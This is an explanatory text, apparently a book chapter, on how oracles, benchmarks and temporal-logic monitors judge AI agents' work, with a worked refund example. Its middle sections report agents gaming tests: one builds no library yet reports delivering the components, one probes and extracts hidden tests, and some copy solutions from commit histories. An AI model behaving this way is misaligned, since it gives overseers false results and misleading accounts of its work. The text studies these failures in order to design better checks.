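Many requirements concern the results of an agent's work, such as a paid refund, a booked flight or working code. Ordinary software can check these results quickly and usually gives the same verdict each time. It can compare a database's final state with a reference, compare several runs with one another, test code the agent wrote, or compare that code's behaviour with an existing program's.

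### Comparing the final state with a reference

τ-bench, the customer-service benchmark from 2024 that Chen's evaluation software misread, works this way: its oracle compares the final database with the one that a reference solution produces. The agent also has to follow a written policy. The benchmark has 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks, and *MUA-RL* (2025) notes that its designers wrote each customer's instructions so that the policy allows only one correct outcome.

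Such a check passes the refund run despite its breaches of R2 and R3. A fuller database might record when the supervisor approved the refund and when the money left, and an oracle could compare those times. But times differ from run to run, so a program that compares whole databases has to ignore them, and therefore misses the evidence they give about R2 and R3.

An agent can also pass by doing nothing. If a customer asks for a refund on somebody else's order, the agent should refuse and leave the database unchanged. An agent that crashes at the first message also leaves it unchanged.

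The designer also has to decide how much of the database to compare. Suppose the agent adds a note about the customer's rent to her file. Comparing the whole database would fail the run, although no clause forbids the note. Checking only the refund would pass it, but would also pass a run in which the agent deleted another customer's order.

The benchmark's successor, *τ²-Bench* (2025), splits the evaluation into checks on the database, the information the agent gave the customer, required actions and statements in ordinary language. It also adds 114 telecom tasks in which the customer has tools too, so the agent has to talk the customer through some steps. Faults remain despite later revisions. *J-tau* (2026), a Japanese benchmark modelled on τ-bench, reports that the original has some unsolvable tasks and others with no stable reference result, and that its method of combining scores overestimates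 some models.

Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, measured how often such verdicts are wrong. Three experts read the traces of 496 tasks from four benchmarks, including the retail part of τ²-Bench, which took about 11 working minutes per task. They disagreed with the official verdict on 92 tasks, or 18.5%. Some database comparisons rejected valid alternative outcomes, some reference answers were wrong, and some checks required an exact string in the agent's message, so an agent could fail by writing "250 dollars" instead of "$250". Two of the four benchmarks use language-model judges, so the 18.5% isn't an error rate for end-state checks alone. The study also used only one agent per benchmark, so it would have missed checks that reject an unusual solution if the agent never tried one.

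Many of these errors begin when somebody writes the task. *τ-Emotion-Bench* (2026), which tests how agents handle emotional customers, generated 580 tasks and had a program replay the reference solutions. People then reviewed all the tasks and found that 101 (17%) needed correction. Replaying a solution shows that the tools accept it, but the solution may still break the policy or fail to do what the customer asked.

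### Reliability over repeated runs

A shop needs an agent that succeeds nearly every time. τ-bench introduced pass^k to measure this. It is the chance that an agent passes the same task in all of *k* runs. If each run passes with probability *p*, independently of the others, pass^k equals *p*ᵏ, so an agent that passes 90% of the time has a 43% chance of passing eight times in a row.

To estimate pass^k for a task, a tester runs it *n* times, counts the *c* passes and calculates

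pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose *k* runs out of *n*. Suppose the refund agent passes 6 of 8 runs. There are 70 ways to choose four of the eight runs, and 15 of them contain only passes, so the estimate for *k* = 4 is 15/70, or 21%. Simply raising 6/8 to the fourth power gives 32%, and on average that method overestimates.

The benchmark averages pass^k over all tasks, so the score depends on how an agent's failures are spread across them. Suppose two agents each pass 80% of their runs. An agent with an 80% chance of passing each task has a pass^4 of 41%, while one that always passes four-fifths of the tasks and always fails the rest has a pass^4 of 80%. The second agent is easier to deploy, at least if the shop can recognise the tasks it fails and give them to a person.

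Coding benchmarks often report pass@k instead, the chance that at least one of *k* runs passes. For the first agent, pass@4 is 99.8%. That figure is useful when somebody can pick the best of four attempts, but the shop can't do that because each attempt could issue a refund.

Errors in the oracle affect these scores too. If the oracle wrongly rejects 5% of good runs at random, a flawless agent has a pass^8 of 66%. A wrong reference answer causes every run of its task to fail, regardless of *k*.

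### Comparing runs when nobody knows the answer

Metamorphic relations, such as the rule that customers with identical orders but different names should get the same decision, need no reference result. Three more would suit the refund agent:

- Rewording a request shouldn't change the decision.
- Raising the amount from $150 to $250 should never lead the agent to seek fewer approvals.
- Mentioning a hardship should never make the outcome worse for the customer.

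Huo and colleagues see metamorphic testing and property-based testing as a useful foundation for testing agents. Property-based testing checks a statement that every run should satisfy, such as "refunds never exceed what the customer paid". Both methods allow harmless variation. But Huo and colleagues add that nobody has yet built a comprehensive framework for handling randomness in an agent's model, tools and memory.

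Two runs of an agent can differ by chance, so a tester has to compare rates over many runs. Suppose the agent grants a refund in 18 of 20 runs under one customer's name and in 15 of 20 under another's. If the name had no effect, a gap at least that large would still appear about 40% of the time. The same proportions in 200 runs per name would be strong evidence of unequal treatment.

A violated relation shows that something went wrong in at least one of the runs, but not which one. The relation can also be mistaken, for example if the reworded request leaves out a detail that matters. Relations also can't detect an error that the agent makes consistently, so an agent that always refunds before the approval could satisfy all of these relations.

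### Hidden tests on code

The best-known oracles for coding agents come from SWE-bench, a 2023 benchmark made from resolved bug reports and feature requests in 12 open-source Python projects. The agent receives the text of a report and the code from before the human fix. When it has changed the code, a program runs two sets of tests that the agent hasn't seen. One set failed before the human fix and should now pass. The other passed both before and after that fix, and shows whether the agent broke something else. The agent solves the problem only if every test passes.

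These tests can't detect errors in behaviour they don't exercise, and they don't measure whether another programmer could maintain the code. They can also reject good work because they were written to check one particular fix. In 2024, OpenAI tried to remove such cases by having three experts review each of 1,699 problems, and it kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes how well that worked. In February 2026 the company audited 138 of the 500 problems, chosen because its o3 model had not solved them consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and another team rechecked any fault they reported. They found serious faults in at least 59.4% of the problems:

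| Fault | Share of the 138 | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tests demand details that the task doesn't mention | 35.5% | Tests import a function by a name that appears only in the human fix |
| Tests demand extra features | 18.8% | The human fix solved three issues, but the task describes one |
| Other | 5.1% | |

That makes about 82 faulty problems, or 16% of the full set even if the other 362 problems are all sound. If no agent could pass a faulty problem, the highest possible score would be about 84%, and the best models had reached 80.9%.

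A test can't distinguish a fix that a model worked out from one that it remembered. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. The tests for one of them required a parameter that the task didn't ask for, and the model's written reasoning shows that it remembered the parameter from the software's release notes. Every model that OpenAI probed could also recite parts of some problems or their solutions.

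The audit is better evidence of false rejections than of false acceptances. OpenAI selected problems that a model often failed, so the audit would have missed tests that let incomplete fixes through. In an earlier study of SWE-bench, 29.6% of the plausible fixes behaved differently from the human-written fix, although a difference isn't always an error.

OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, and withdrew that recommendation in July 2026. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* explains the second audit:

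1. An automatic filter read the instructions, tests and failed attempts for all 731 public tasks, and flagged 286 as suspicious.
2. Investigator agents examined each flagged task several times. They could run the tests and read the surrounding code. A researcher then made the final judgement, and this route found 200 broken tasks (27.4%).
3. Separately, five engineers reviewed each flagged task. They formed their own view before they saw the filter's analysis, and this route found 249 broken tasks (34.1%).

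From these two figures, OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. Nobody outside the company has checked that estimate. The true share could be higher, because neither route covered the 445 tasks that the filter passed. The two routes also gave different rates for weak tests. The engineers chose "tests that let incomplete fixes pass" as the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks, while the agents' route gave 4.1%.

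Agents can still pass broken tasks. The best model passed 80.3% of the 731 tasks, or about 587. If 200 tasks are broken, only 531 are sound, so the model must have passed at least 56 broken ones. Weak tests, lucky guesses, memory or copying could explain this. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, which ranks AI models, had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' commit histories.

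### Comparing with a reference program

If a working program already exists, a tester can require the agent's program to behave the same way. This avoids ambiguous instructions, but the old program's bugs carry over. The comparison also covers only the behaviour the tests exercise, and ignores how the agent's program is built.

In *Building to the Test*, Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz (2026) show how much that last gap can matter. They gave coding agents a table component written in React, a framework for web interfaces, and asked for an equivalent library in another framework, Angular. A library is code that other programs can reuse. Its behaviour is visible only when a program uses it, so the tests ran on a small demonstration page. Each of the 222 tests compared one behaviour with that of the React original, which passed them all.

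The researchers used GitHub Copilot CLI with two models and varied the agents' access to the tests. Some agents had no access, while others could run the tests as they worked and see each test's name and result, but not its code. Some of the agents with access also received a prompt that described the tests as "a development aid, not as the goal". Each model had three runs under each of these three conditions, 18 in all.

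Afterwards, the researchers checked whether four table functions, such as sorting and selecting rows, ran through the library. In the results below, "bypassed" means that at least one of the four worked only because the agent had written it into the demonstration page.

| Access to the tests | Claude Opus 4.7: tests passed | Library bypassed | GPT-5.5: tests passed | Library bypassed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
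| None | 177, 165, 189 | 0 of 3 runs | 148, 166, 173 | 0 of 3 runs |
| Yes, with the warning | 222, 222, 222 | 0 of 3 runs | 221, 222, 161 | 2 of 3 runs |
| Yes, without the warning | 222, 222, 222 | 2 of 3 runs | 222, 221, 221 | 3 of 3 runs |

Agents without the tests delivered real but unfinished libraries. When agents had access to the tests, nearly every score was perfect or one short of it, but 7 of the 11 runs in which an agent used the tests bypassed the library. One GPT-5.5 run produced a single file of 1,758 lines and no library, though the agent reported delivering the requested components. In the run that scored 161, the agent could have run the tests but never did, and it delivered a genuine library with gaps.

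To confirm their reading of the code, the researchers disabled parts of the libraries and ran the tests again. In one GPT-5.5 run, all 29 tests on resizing columns still passed, so the library's resizing code had been doing nothing. In a Claude run with the same total score, 12 of the 29 failed.

Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz don't call this cheating, because the tests were fair and a correct library would have passed them. The agents passed tests that were accurate but incomplete, and neglected what the tests left out. Eighteen runs on one task can't show how common this is. The comparison is also less clean than the table suggests, because agents without the tests built no demonstration page into which they could have moved the functions. The researchers instead wrote pages that called each of those agents' libraries.

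### When the score depends on what counts as cheating

Some agents break the rules of a test. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, encountered this when it measured the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete with a 50% success rate, where length is the time a skilled person would need. METR estimates it using a suite of more than 100 software tasks.

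METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR detected more cheating than with any other public model it had tested in the same set-up, and the result depended almost entirely on how it scored those attempts:

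| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Count as failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

Counting cheating as failure suits an organization that wants to know how often an agent does a job properly. But it may underestimate what the model can do, since a model that cheated on a task might have solved it honestly. Counting cheating as success credits the model with work it didn't do. Discarding attempts that involved cheating removed all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate.

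METR considers none of the three figures a robust measurement. Even the lowest depends on how much of the cheating METR detected, and METR believes the wording of the tasks and prompts can affect how often a model cheats. OpenAI had the right to review the post before publication, but METR says the review didn't change its conclusions.

### Can tests be made harder to game?

Critics of automatic tests argue that an agent will learn to satisfy whatever the test measures. The results above support this argument, and researchers' fixes have only partly worked.

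Hiding the tests, the oldest fix, stops an agent from copying expected answers out of the test code. But GPT-5.6 Sol found ways to extract hidden material, and the Copilot agents needed only the names of the tests. Writing new tasks in private should reduce the advantage agents get from remembering published ones. OpenAI now favours this and cites a benchmark of professional work in which trained reviewers grade the results, but it hasn't yet shown that private coding tasks have fewer faulty tests.

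Warning the agent in the prompt may help a little. With the warning, 2 of 6 runs bypassed the library, compared with 5 of 6 without it. The evidence is weak because the groups were small and the researchers changed other parts of the prompt at the same time. Also, one of the four warned runs that didn't bypass the library was the one in which the agent never used the tests.

There is better evidence for adding a second check on something the score doesn't cover. Disabling parts of the library exposed all 12 cases where an agent had written working library code and then not used it. This check took few resources, but someone first had to suspect that the library might be unused. If agents could run the check themselves, they might satisfy it as narrowly as they satisfied the 222 tests.

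A designer can also prevent a persuasive answer from making up for missing work. Vaghasiya and colleagues built a benchmark, Tool-Veritas, in which code first checks separate facts about the final state, such as whether a calendar entry exists. A language model judges the remaining qualities, such as the clarity of a confirmation, only if all those checks pass, so its judgement can't override a failed check. The verdicts matched expert judgement in 95.5% of cases, compared with 81.5% in their audit of other benchmarks, but the tasks were different and the researchers were testing their own design.

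### Checking the steps as well as the result

A robot can reach the right result in the wrong way. In a simulated test, a robot had to put a bottle in a cabinet and close the door. It left the bottle just outside, and the closing door pushed the bottle in. The benchmark's oracle passed the run because the final state was correct.

Valle, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *MANGO*, generate oracles that check each step of such a task. Their system works in three stages:

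1. From a set of example instructions, it builds a library of basic actions, such as "open", "pick up" and "place".
2. For each action, it writes a condition that the simulator can test. For "open the fridge", the condition is that the fridge door is open.
3. For a new instruction, it selects the actions, fills in the objects and sets the order.

At each stage, one model proposes a solution, several smaller ones look for faults, and another accepts the solution or sends it back with corrections. For "store the bottle of water in the fridge", the result is

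(open fridge ∥ pick up bottle) ≺ place bottle in fridge ≺ close fridge

where ∥ means "in either order" and ≺ means "before". A similar oracle for the refund agent, with "supervisor approves ≺ agent refunds ≺ agent confirms", would catch the early refund but not the late confirmation, because it contains no times.

Valle and colleagues ran these oracles on 2,814 simulated executions, and 91% of the verdicts agreed with those of the existing end-state oracles. The end-state oracles also made mistakes, so this figure measures agreement rather than accuracy. The researchers examined all 263 disagreements. In 85 cases on one of the two benchmarks, the generated oracle was wrong because it had filled in the details of a condition incorrectly. The paper reports 48 other cases like the bottle and the door, but its table shows only 25 disagreements of that type for the tasks it names.

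The new oracles could also identify the first failed step in a run. People who watched videos of 336 failed runs judged that the oracles had done so correctly in 78% of cases. At first the figure was only 50%, because two of the simulator's functions were faulty. One measured height from the floor, so it reported that an object resting on a table had been lifted. Errors in the labeller can likewise make a correct rule give the wrong result.

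Writing these oracles automatically is still unreliable. The simulator could execute 79% of them on one benchmark and 93% on the other, and the agreement figures cover only those. Removing the first stage raised the share on the first benchmark to 99%, but the new oracles were easier to run because most of them left out the intermediate steps and checked little beyond the final result.

Checking steps can also miss a bad final state. In 48 runs of one task, an object went into a container and then bounced out. The generated oracle had already recorded the step as complete and passed the run, while the end-state oracle failed it. Valle and colleagues blame the simulator's physics, since a real object wouldn't have bounced. But a real agent can also undo its own work, for example by issuing a refund and then cancelling it, so an oracle that checks the steps should also check the final state.

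## Judging the order and timing of actions

An oracle such as "supervisor approves ≺ agent refunds ≺ agent confirms" fixes one order for one task. But the shop's clauses must hold in every run, including those with two refunds, no refunds, or events that nobody listed. Temporal logic can express a clause once for all these runs, and a program can check it event by event while the agent works.

### Always, eventually and until

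Linear temporal logic (LTL) treats a run as a sequence of moments, and the labeller reports which elementary statements, such as "refund" or "approval", are true at each one. The refund run has six moments. Three of LTL's operators do most of the work here:

- **G p** ("always p"): p is true now and at every later moment.
- **F p** ("eventually p"): p is true now or at some later moment.
- **p U q** ("p until q"): q is true now or at some later moment, and p is true at every moment before that one.

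For example, G(refund → F confirmation) means that a confirmation eventually follows every refund. The refund run meets this rule because the formula doesn't include the 10-minute limit.

The obvious formula for the order in R2 is ¬refund U approval, or "no refund until approval". But, as with the aircraft's navigation modules, the standard "until" also requires an approval to arrive at some point. If the supervisor turns a request down and the agent correctly pays nothing, the formula is false. Logicians therefore also use a weak until, written W, which drops that demand:

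p W q = (p U q) ∨ G p

The formula ¬refund W approval is true if an approval arrives before any refund, or if the agent never issues a refund. It leaves out the $200 threshold, the 24 hours and which refund the supervisor approved, so it covers only part of R2.

### Verdicts on an unfinished run

LTL formulas describe infinite sequences, which suits programs such as operating systems that are not supposed to stop. A monitor has seen only finitely many moments, so its verdict depends on what could still happen:

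- **Violated:** every possible continuation breaks the rule.
- **Satisfied:** every possible continuation complies with it.
- **Undecided:** some continuations comply and others don't.

At 09:03 the rule ¬refund W approval is undecided. At 09:05 it is violated, and the approval at 09:06 can't repair it.

The verdicts on R4 and R5 were undecided because evidence was missing. Here, the verdict can be undecided even when the log is complete. A monitor should report the two cases separately so that its users know whether they can wait for a verdict or need better records.

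Some rules can never receive certain verdicts, however long the monitor waits:

| Rule | Formula | Can a monitor report a violation? | Can it report satisfaction? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No refund until approval | ¬refund W approval | Yes, at a refund with no earlier approval | Yes, at the first approval |
| Never reveal another customer's data | G ¬leak | Yes, at the leak | No |
| Eventually confirm | F confirmation | No | Yes, at the confirmation |
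| A confirmation eventually follows every refund | G(refund → F confirmation) | No | No |

The first two rules are *safety properties*. A run that breaks a safety property does so after finitely many events, and nothing later can undo the violation. The last two are *liveness properties*, which means that whatever has happened so far, some continuation still complies. For example, a customer who has waited a year for a confirmation could still get one tomorrow.

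"Safety" in this sense has nothing to do with harm. "Every message ends with a full stop" is a safety property, while "the agent eventually warns the customer about the fraud" is a liveness property. Some rules combine the two, such as the standard until, ¬refund U approval, which combines the safety property ¬refund W approval with the liveness property F approval.

### What a deadline changes

A deadline turns "eventually confirm" into a safety property. R3 allows 10 minutes from the refund, so if 09:15 passes without a confirmation, the monitor can report a violation. For each refund, it reaches a verdict within 10 minutes.

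Even with a deadline as long as 30 days, a monitor can decide whether the rule was met, although it has to keep each unconfirmed refund on file for up to a month. A confirmation on day 31 would meet the original rule but break the new one, so adding a deadline to make the rule checkable also changes the requirement.

The end of a run can also serve as a deadline. Once the shop closes a conversation, there are no continuations left to consider, so the monitor can fail any refund that is still unconfirmed and pass "no refund until approval" if the agent never issued a refund. This works only if the run is over. If a confirmation email is still queued when the log closes and goes out a minute later, the monitor will wrongly fail the run.

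### Rewriting the rule after each event

A monitor could save the whole trace and evaluate each formula from the beginning after every event. *Progression* avoids this. After each moment, a program replaces the formula with whatever the rest of the run still has to satisfy. The rewriting follows fixed equations, where prg(φ) stands for the result of progressing φ through the current moment:

- prg(p) = true if p holds now, and false otherwise
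- prg(¬φ) = ¬prg(φ)
- prg(φ ∧ ψ) = prg(φ) ∧ prg(ψ)
- prg(X φ) = φ
- prg(G φ) = prg(φ) ∧ G φ
- prg(F φ) = prg(φ) ∨ F φ
- prg(φ U ψ) = prg(ψ) ∨ (prg(φ) ∧ (φ U ψ))

The last equation also works with W in place of U. If the formula becomes "true", the rule is satisfied, and if it becomes "false", the rule is violated. For the refund run, let R be the rule ¬refund W approval:

| Time | Event | Progression | What remains | Verdict |
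| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 09:00 | Refund requested | false ∨ (true ∧ R) | R | Undecided |
| 09:02 | Identity verified | false ∨ (true ∧ R) | R | Undecided |
| 09:03 | Approval requested | false ∨ (true ∧ R) | R | Undecided |
| 09:05 | Refund issued | false ∨ (false ∧ R) | false | Violated |
| 09:06 | Approval granted | false | false | Violated |
| 09:18 | Confirmation sent | false | false | Violated |

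If the approval had come at 09:05 and the refund at 09:06, the fourth row would contain true ∨ (true ∧ R). That simplifies to "true", and the monitor would report that the rule was satisfied.

Correct rewriting can still produce a wrong verdict in two ways. In the same table, if the labeller mistakes "approval requested" for an approval, the formula becomes "true" at 09:03 and the monitor misses the early refund. The formula also stays "true" from then on, so a second refund an hour later, without any approval, would not change the verdict, because R restricts only what happens before the first approval. To cover every refund, the shop needs one copy of the rule per order. First-order versions of LTL provide this by letting a formula refer to "any order", and *AgentLTL* uses a language derived from one of them.

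What remains of a formula can be informative while the verdict is still open. Take G(refund → F confirmation). After the refund at 09:05, it becomes

F confirmation ∧ G(refund → F confirmation)

The first part means that the agent must still give this customer a confirmation. At 09:18 that part disappears, leaving the original formula. A developer can read the remaining formula directly, which is harder with the usual alternative of compiling all the rules into one state machine. A developer can also add or remove a rule during a run without rebuilding anything.

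Progression sometimes fails to reach a verdict that is already certain. Suppose one rule requires the agent to issue a refund eventually and another forbids refunds. No run can satisfy both, so the correct verdict is "violated" from the start. But until a refund happens, rewriting F refund ∧ G ¬refund returns the same formula, and the verdict stays inconclusive. Such cases seem to be rare in real specifications, and a solver can find contradictions like this one before the agent runs.

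### A language model labels, logic judges

TRAC (Temporal Rule Assessment and Compliance) is a family of algorithms from 2026 that combines progression with a labeller for agents' text. It needs only the agent's inputs and outputs, so an outside auditor without access to the model could use it. At each step:

1. The agent produces an output.
2. The labeller reads the history up to that point and returns the elementary statements that are true.
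3. A program progresses each rule through those statements.
4. The monitor reports violated, satisfied or undecided. If the formula changed, it also stores the step as part of a *witness*, a list of the events that led to the verdict.

The labeller can be ordinary code, a trained classifier or a language model. It needs the history because a message often can't be labelled correctly on its own. For example, "Fine by me" from a supervisor is an approval only if somebody has just asked for one.

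In the basic version, a violated rule stays violated for the rest of the run, so repeated violations can't be counted, and one labelling error can decide a rule's verdict permanently. A second version restores the original formula after each violation or satisfaction, but this reset also discards anything else the formula still required. Suppose the agent must confirm each refund within ten minutes, and it issues refunds at 09:05 and 09:07 but confirms neither. The monitor reports a violation at 09:15 and resets, which deletes the second refund's 09:17 deadline. Using a separate copy of the rule for each refund would prevent this.

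TRAC comes with a proof that its verdicts are correct if the labeller never assigns a wrong statement or omits a relevant one. If TRAC reports a violation, no continuation can satisfy the formula, and if it reports satisfaction, no continuation can violate it. The proof doesn't cover errors in translating the rule into the formula.

#### The audit experiment

TRAC's developers tested it on agents in three simulated environments:

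- **Trucks**, a problem from the 5th International Planning Competition. The agent delivers 20 packages with one truck under 27 rules, such as "package 2 should be delivered before package 1" and "load package 1 at most once".
- **TextWorld**, a text game in which the agent cooks a meal. Its four rules include examining each item in the step after taking it, and taking the knife only to cut something within the next four steps.
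- **ScienceWorld**, a text game about school science. One of its five rules requires the agent to measure a substance's temperature before putting it in a box.

Several language models, acting as agents, produced the logs. The agents knew the rules but sometimes broke them. The developers compared four ways of finding the violations. The first was a language-model judge that received the log and the rules in English. The second judge also received, for each rule, one to three examples of runs that complied with it or broke it. The third judge received those examples and a correct list of the elementary statements true at each step. The fourth method was TRAC with resets, which used a language model only as the labeller.

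They measured performance with the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of an auditor's reports that are correct) and recall (the share of the real cases that it reports):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If there are ten violations to find and an auditor reports eight, of which six are real, its precision is 0.75, its recall is 0.60 and its F1 is 0.67.

TRAC had the highest F1 in all three environments. Even with a small model as its labeller, it did better than the largest models as judges. Giving a judge the correct statements for every step didn't reliably improve its score, so failing to recognise individual events can't fully explain the judges' errors. The judges apparently had trouble working out whether the events formed a forbidden pattern.

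The labelling models were less accurate in Trucks than in the other two environments. In TextWorld and ScienceWorld, nearly all of them labelled 98% or 99% of statements correctly, and the lowest score was 87%, from the 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 in TextWorld. In Trucks, all six models scored between 77% and 79%. A small model and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored almost the same there, so the models' ability is probably not the limit. The wording of the statements or the labelling instructions may be at fault, in which case a better model wouldn't help.

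Even 98% accuracy per label may be too low for a long run. If a verdict depends on 50 labels and the errors are independent, all 50 are right only 36% of the time (0.98⁵⁰). Many errors are harmless, though. For example, missing the identity check in the refund run doesn't affect the verdict on the approval.

The comparison also favours TRAC because the correct answers came from TRAC itself, with resets, using exact labels that ordinary code extracted from the simulated world. TRAC with a language model could therefore lose points only through labelling errors, while a judge could also lose them by reading an English rule differently from the formula or by attaching a violation to a different step. Under the knife rule, for example, if the agent takes the knife and never cuts anything, the violation belongs to the fourth step afterwards, and a judge that flags the step where the agent took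 the knife is marked wrong.

This test also would not reveal a formula that misrepresented its rule. In two of the environments, the developers had translated the rules into LTL by hand, so any mistake would have gone into both TRAC and the answer key. Labels from people who had read only the English rules would have tested the translation as well. A rule like "package 2 before package 1" seems hard to mistranslate, so the finding that judges struggle with order probably holds.

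### How judges lose track of order

Researchers can measure this difficulty more directly with artificial traces, where the right answer follows from a formula. Tang, Nuamah and Belle (2024), in *LTLBench*, generated 2,000 temporal-reasoning problems from LTL, tested 12 models on them, and examined how performance changed as the number of operators and events grew. TRAC's developers took a similar approach to judging, using traces in which each step had a random animal, shape, colour and number, as in "a red oval (number 19) alongside a deer". Because these details were random, a model couldn't guess the next step the way it could guess that a payment follows an invoice.

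The simple rule was F(A ∧ X F B), meaning that A happens at some point and B happens at some later step. The complex rule was a tree of such sequences with 16 alternative paths, all ending in the same event. Half of the traces complied, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

The developers first varied the distance between A and B from 1 step to 1,000. Smaller models began to lose accuracy at around 10 steps and eventually did little better than chance. The strongest models handled the simple rule at every distance but declined similarly on the complex one. However, the traces got longer as the distance grew, so length alone may explain some of the decline.

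When models judged up to 20 rules at once on the same trace, accuracy fell as rules were added. The drop again occurred mostly in smaller models when the rules were simple, but in all models when they were complex. Adding irrelevant objects to each step had a similar effect. Rewriting a rule in more precise English, or supplying the LTL formula beside it, didn't reliably help.

This suggests that a judge checking R1 to R3 together over a long conversation with the refund agent may well miss an early refund, even if it would notice one in a six-line trace. Other judges may not have this weakness, because the models tested date from 2024 and 2025, had no tools, and were asked for a one-word answer. A current model that wrote a short script to compare the timestamps would avoid most of the problem. It would then be checking the pattern with code, much as TRAC does, but nobody would have reviewed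 that code.

### Predicting a violation

By the time a monitor reports the early refund, the money has gone. A third version of TRAC tries to estimate the risk beforehand. It samples several possible continuations from the agent, progresses the rules through each one, and calculates

estimated risk = continuations with a violation / continuations sampled

If the agent refunds too early in 3 of 10 sampled continuations, the estimated risk is 30%. Whenever the risk reaches a chosen threshold, TRAC intervenes. Its developers looked three steps ahead and tried three interventions:

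- **Resampling:** The system generates five outputs and keeps the one with the fewest predicted violations.
- **Reminding:** It translates what remains of the threatened rule into English and adds it to the agent's prompt.
- **Switching:** A copy of the same model, which has instructions to follow the rules but none to do the task, chooses the next action.

Each method ran 40 times per environment. Every combination of model and environment had fewer violations with at least one of the interventions, and the agents' task scores stayed about the same. Finding that at least one works is a modest result, since a developer wouldn't know in advance which intervention would work for a new agent.

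If a violation has a 5% chance of occurring, ten sampled continuations will miss it about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰), so the method suits frequent violations better than rare ones. Sampling ten continuations of three steps also takes about 30 extra model calls at every step. The later steps in each sample receive no new input, so the prediction can't account for a supervisor approving the refund or a customer canceling the request in the meantime.

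The basic monitor needs no such guesses, and it works equally well on old logs. An auditor can feed it a stored trace one event at a time and collect the verdicts. Similarly, *AgentLTL* uses the same rules to score finished traces and to check the run so far before each tool call takes effect.

### Minutes instead of moments

Ordinary LTL knows which event came first but not how much time passed between them. Metric temporal logic (MTL) adds time limits to the operators, so R3 becomes

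G(refund → F[0, 10 min] confirmation)

The limits count from the refund, because the "eventually" is inside the "always". MTL is also useful for traffic rules, which often depend on how long something lasts. *TR2MTL* (Manas, Zwicklbauer and Paschke, 2024) uses language models, supervised by a person, to translate traffic rules into MTL so that a program can check whether autonomous vehicles comply.

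Signal temporal logic, the language that ClarifySTL writes, can also give each verdict a signed margin. A positive margin shows how comfortably the run complied, and a negative one shows how badly it failed. For R3, the margin is the deadline minus the time of the confirmation:

09:15 − 09:18 = −3 minutes

The monitor can report a verdict of violation as soon as the 09:15 deadline has passed, but it can't calculate the margin until the confirmation arrives at 09:18. Before the deadline, it can report the time left, such as three minutes at 09:12.

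R2 sets two limits on an approval: it must come before the refund, and no more than 24 hours before. When a rule requires two things, the margin is the smaller of the two. For an approval at time *a* and a refund at time *t*, that gives

min(t − a, 24 h − (t − a))

In the refund run, t − a is −1 minute and the other term is 24 hours and 1 minute. The margin is the smaller of the two, so R2 fails by one minute. If there are several approvals, one valid approval is enough, so the rule uses the largest of their margins. "Always" works like "and", so its margin is the smallest over the whole run, while the margin for "eventually" is the largest.

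Margins in different units can't be compared without scaling. A refund $50 over a limit has a margin of −50 and a confirmation three minutes late has a margin of −3, but the first isn't 17 times as bad. Averages can also hide violations. If one confirmation has a margin of 8 minutes and another has a margin of −3, the average is 2.5 minutes, although one customer waited too long.

#### Percentiles

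Developers often describe delays over many runs by percentiles. Suppose the shop issues 1,000 refunds, and half of the confirmations go out within 2 minutes, 95% within 8 and 99% within 14. R3 applies to each refund, so between 10 and 50 of the runs break it, even though the typical customer waits 2 minutes.

"99% of confirmations go out within 10 minutes" would be a different requirement. No single run could violate it, and testing it takes many runs. With 50 runs, the 99th percentile is essentially the slowest run. It takes 299 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one delay from the slowest 1%.

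Missing confirmations can distort these figures. If the agent confirms 95 of 100 refunds within five minutes and forgets the other five, the log contains only the 95 short delays, and a report based on those would show perfect compliance. The five forgotten confirmations have to count as infinitely late.

#### Tolerance

When a deadline is exact, a small measurement error can produce a false verdict. Suppose a confirmation must be sent within 10 minutes of a payment, and the payment and mail systems' clocks may each be wrong by up to 5 seconds. The measured delay may then be wrong by up to 10 seconds, so the monitor could pass confirmations with a measured delay of up to 9 minutes 50 seconds, fail those over 10 minutes 10 seconds, and leave the rest undecided. If both times come from the same clock, a constant error cancels out.

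A designer can instead widen the accepted range, as the ARE verifier does by accepting actions up to 25 seconds late. This prevents false rejections but also accepts some actions that really were late. A tolerance of 25 seconds would make little difference to R3, but it would be too large for a rule with a limit of 10 seconds.

### Clock errors

Even with a correct rule and labeller, a monitor can produce wrong verdicts if it measures time badly. The simplest error is to count events instead of minutes. A programmer who has only LTL might approximate R3 as "a confirmation within 10 events of the refund". This version passes the refund run despite the 13-minute delay, because the confirmation is the second event after the refund. It would reject a run where, after the refund, the agent looked up 12 records and then sent the confirmation, all within one minute.

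Filtering the log affects any limit that is counted in steps. Suppose a developer removes read-only actions from the TextWorld logs to save space. The agent takes the knife, looks around three times, opens a drawer, and then chops a carrot. It chops the carrot five steps after taking the knife, which breaks the rule, but the filtered log shows a gap of only two steps, so the agent passes. Extra log entries cause the opposite error. If an agent examines an item immediately after taking it but the software records a heartbeat between the two actions, the agent fails a rule that requires it to examine the item "in the next step".

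Filtering can make a monitor detect a missed deadline late or not at all, even when the monitor uses real times. Many monitors run only when an event arrives. On the refund trace, such a monitor would run at 09:06 and then not again until 09:18, three minutes after the deadline. If the confirmation never came and nothing else happened, it might never run again. The monitor therefore needs either a timer for 09:15 or regular clock events in the log that the filter keeps.

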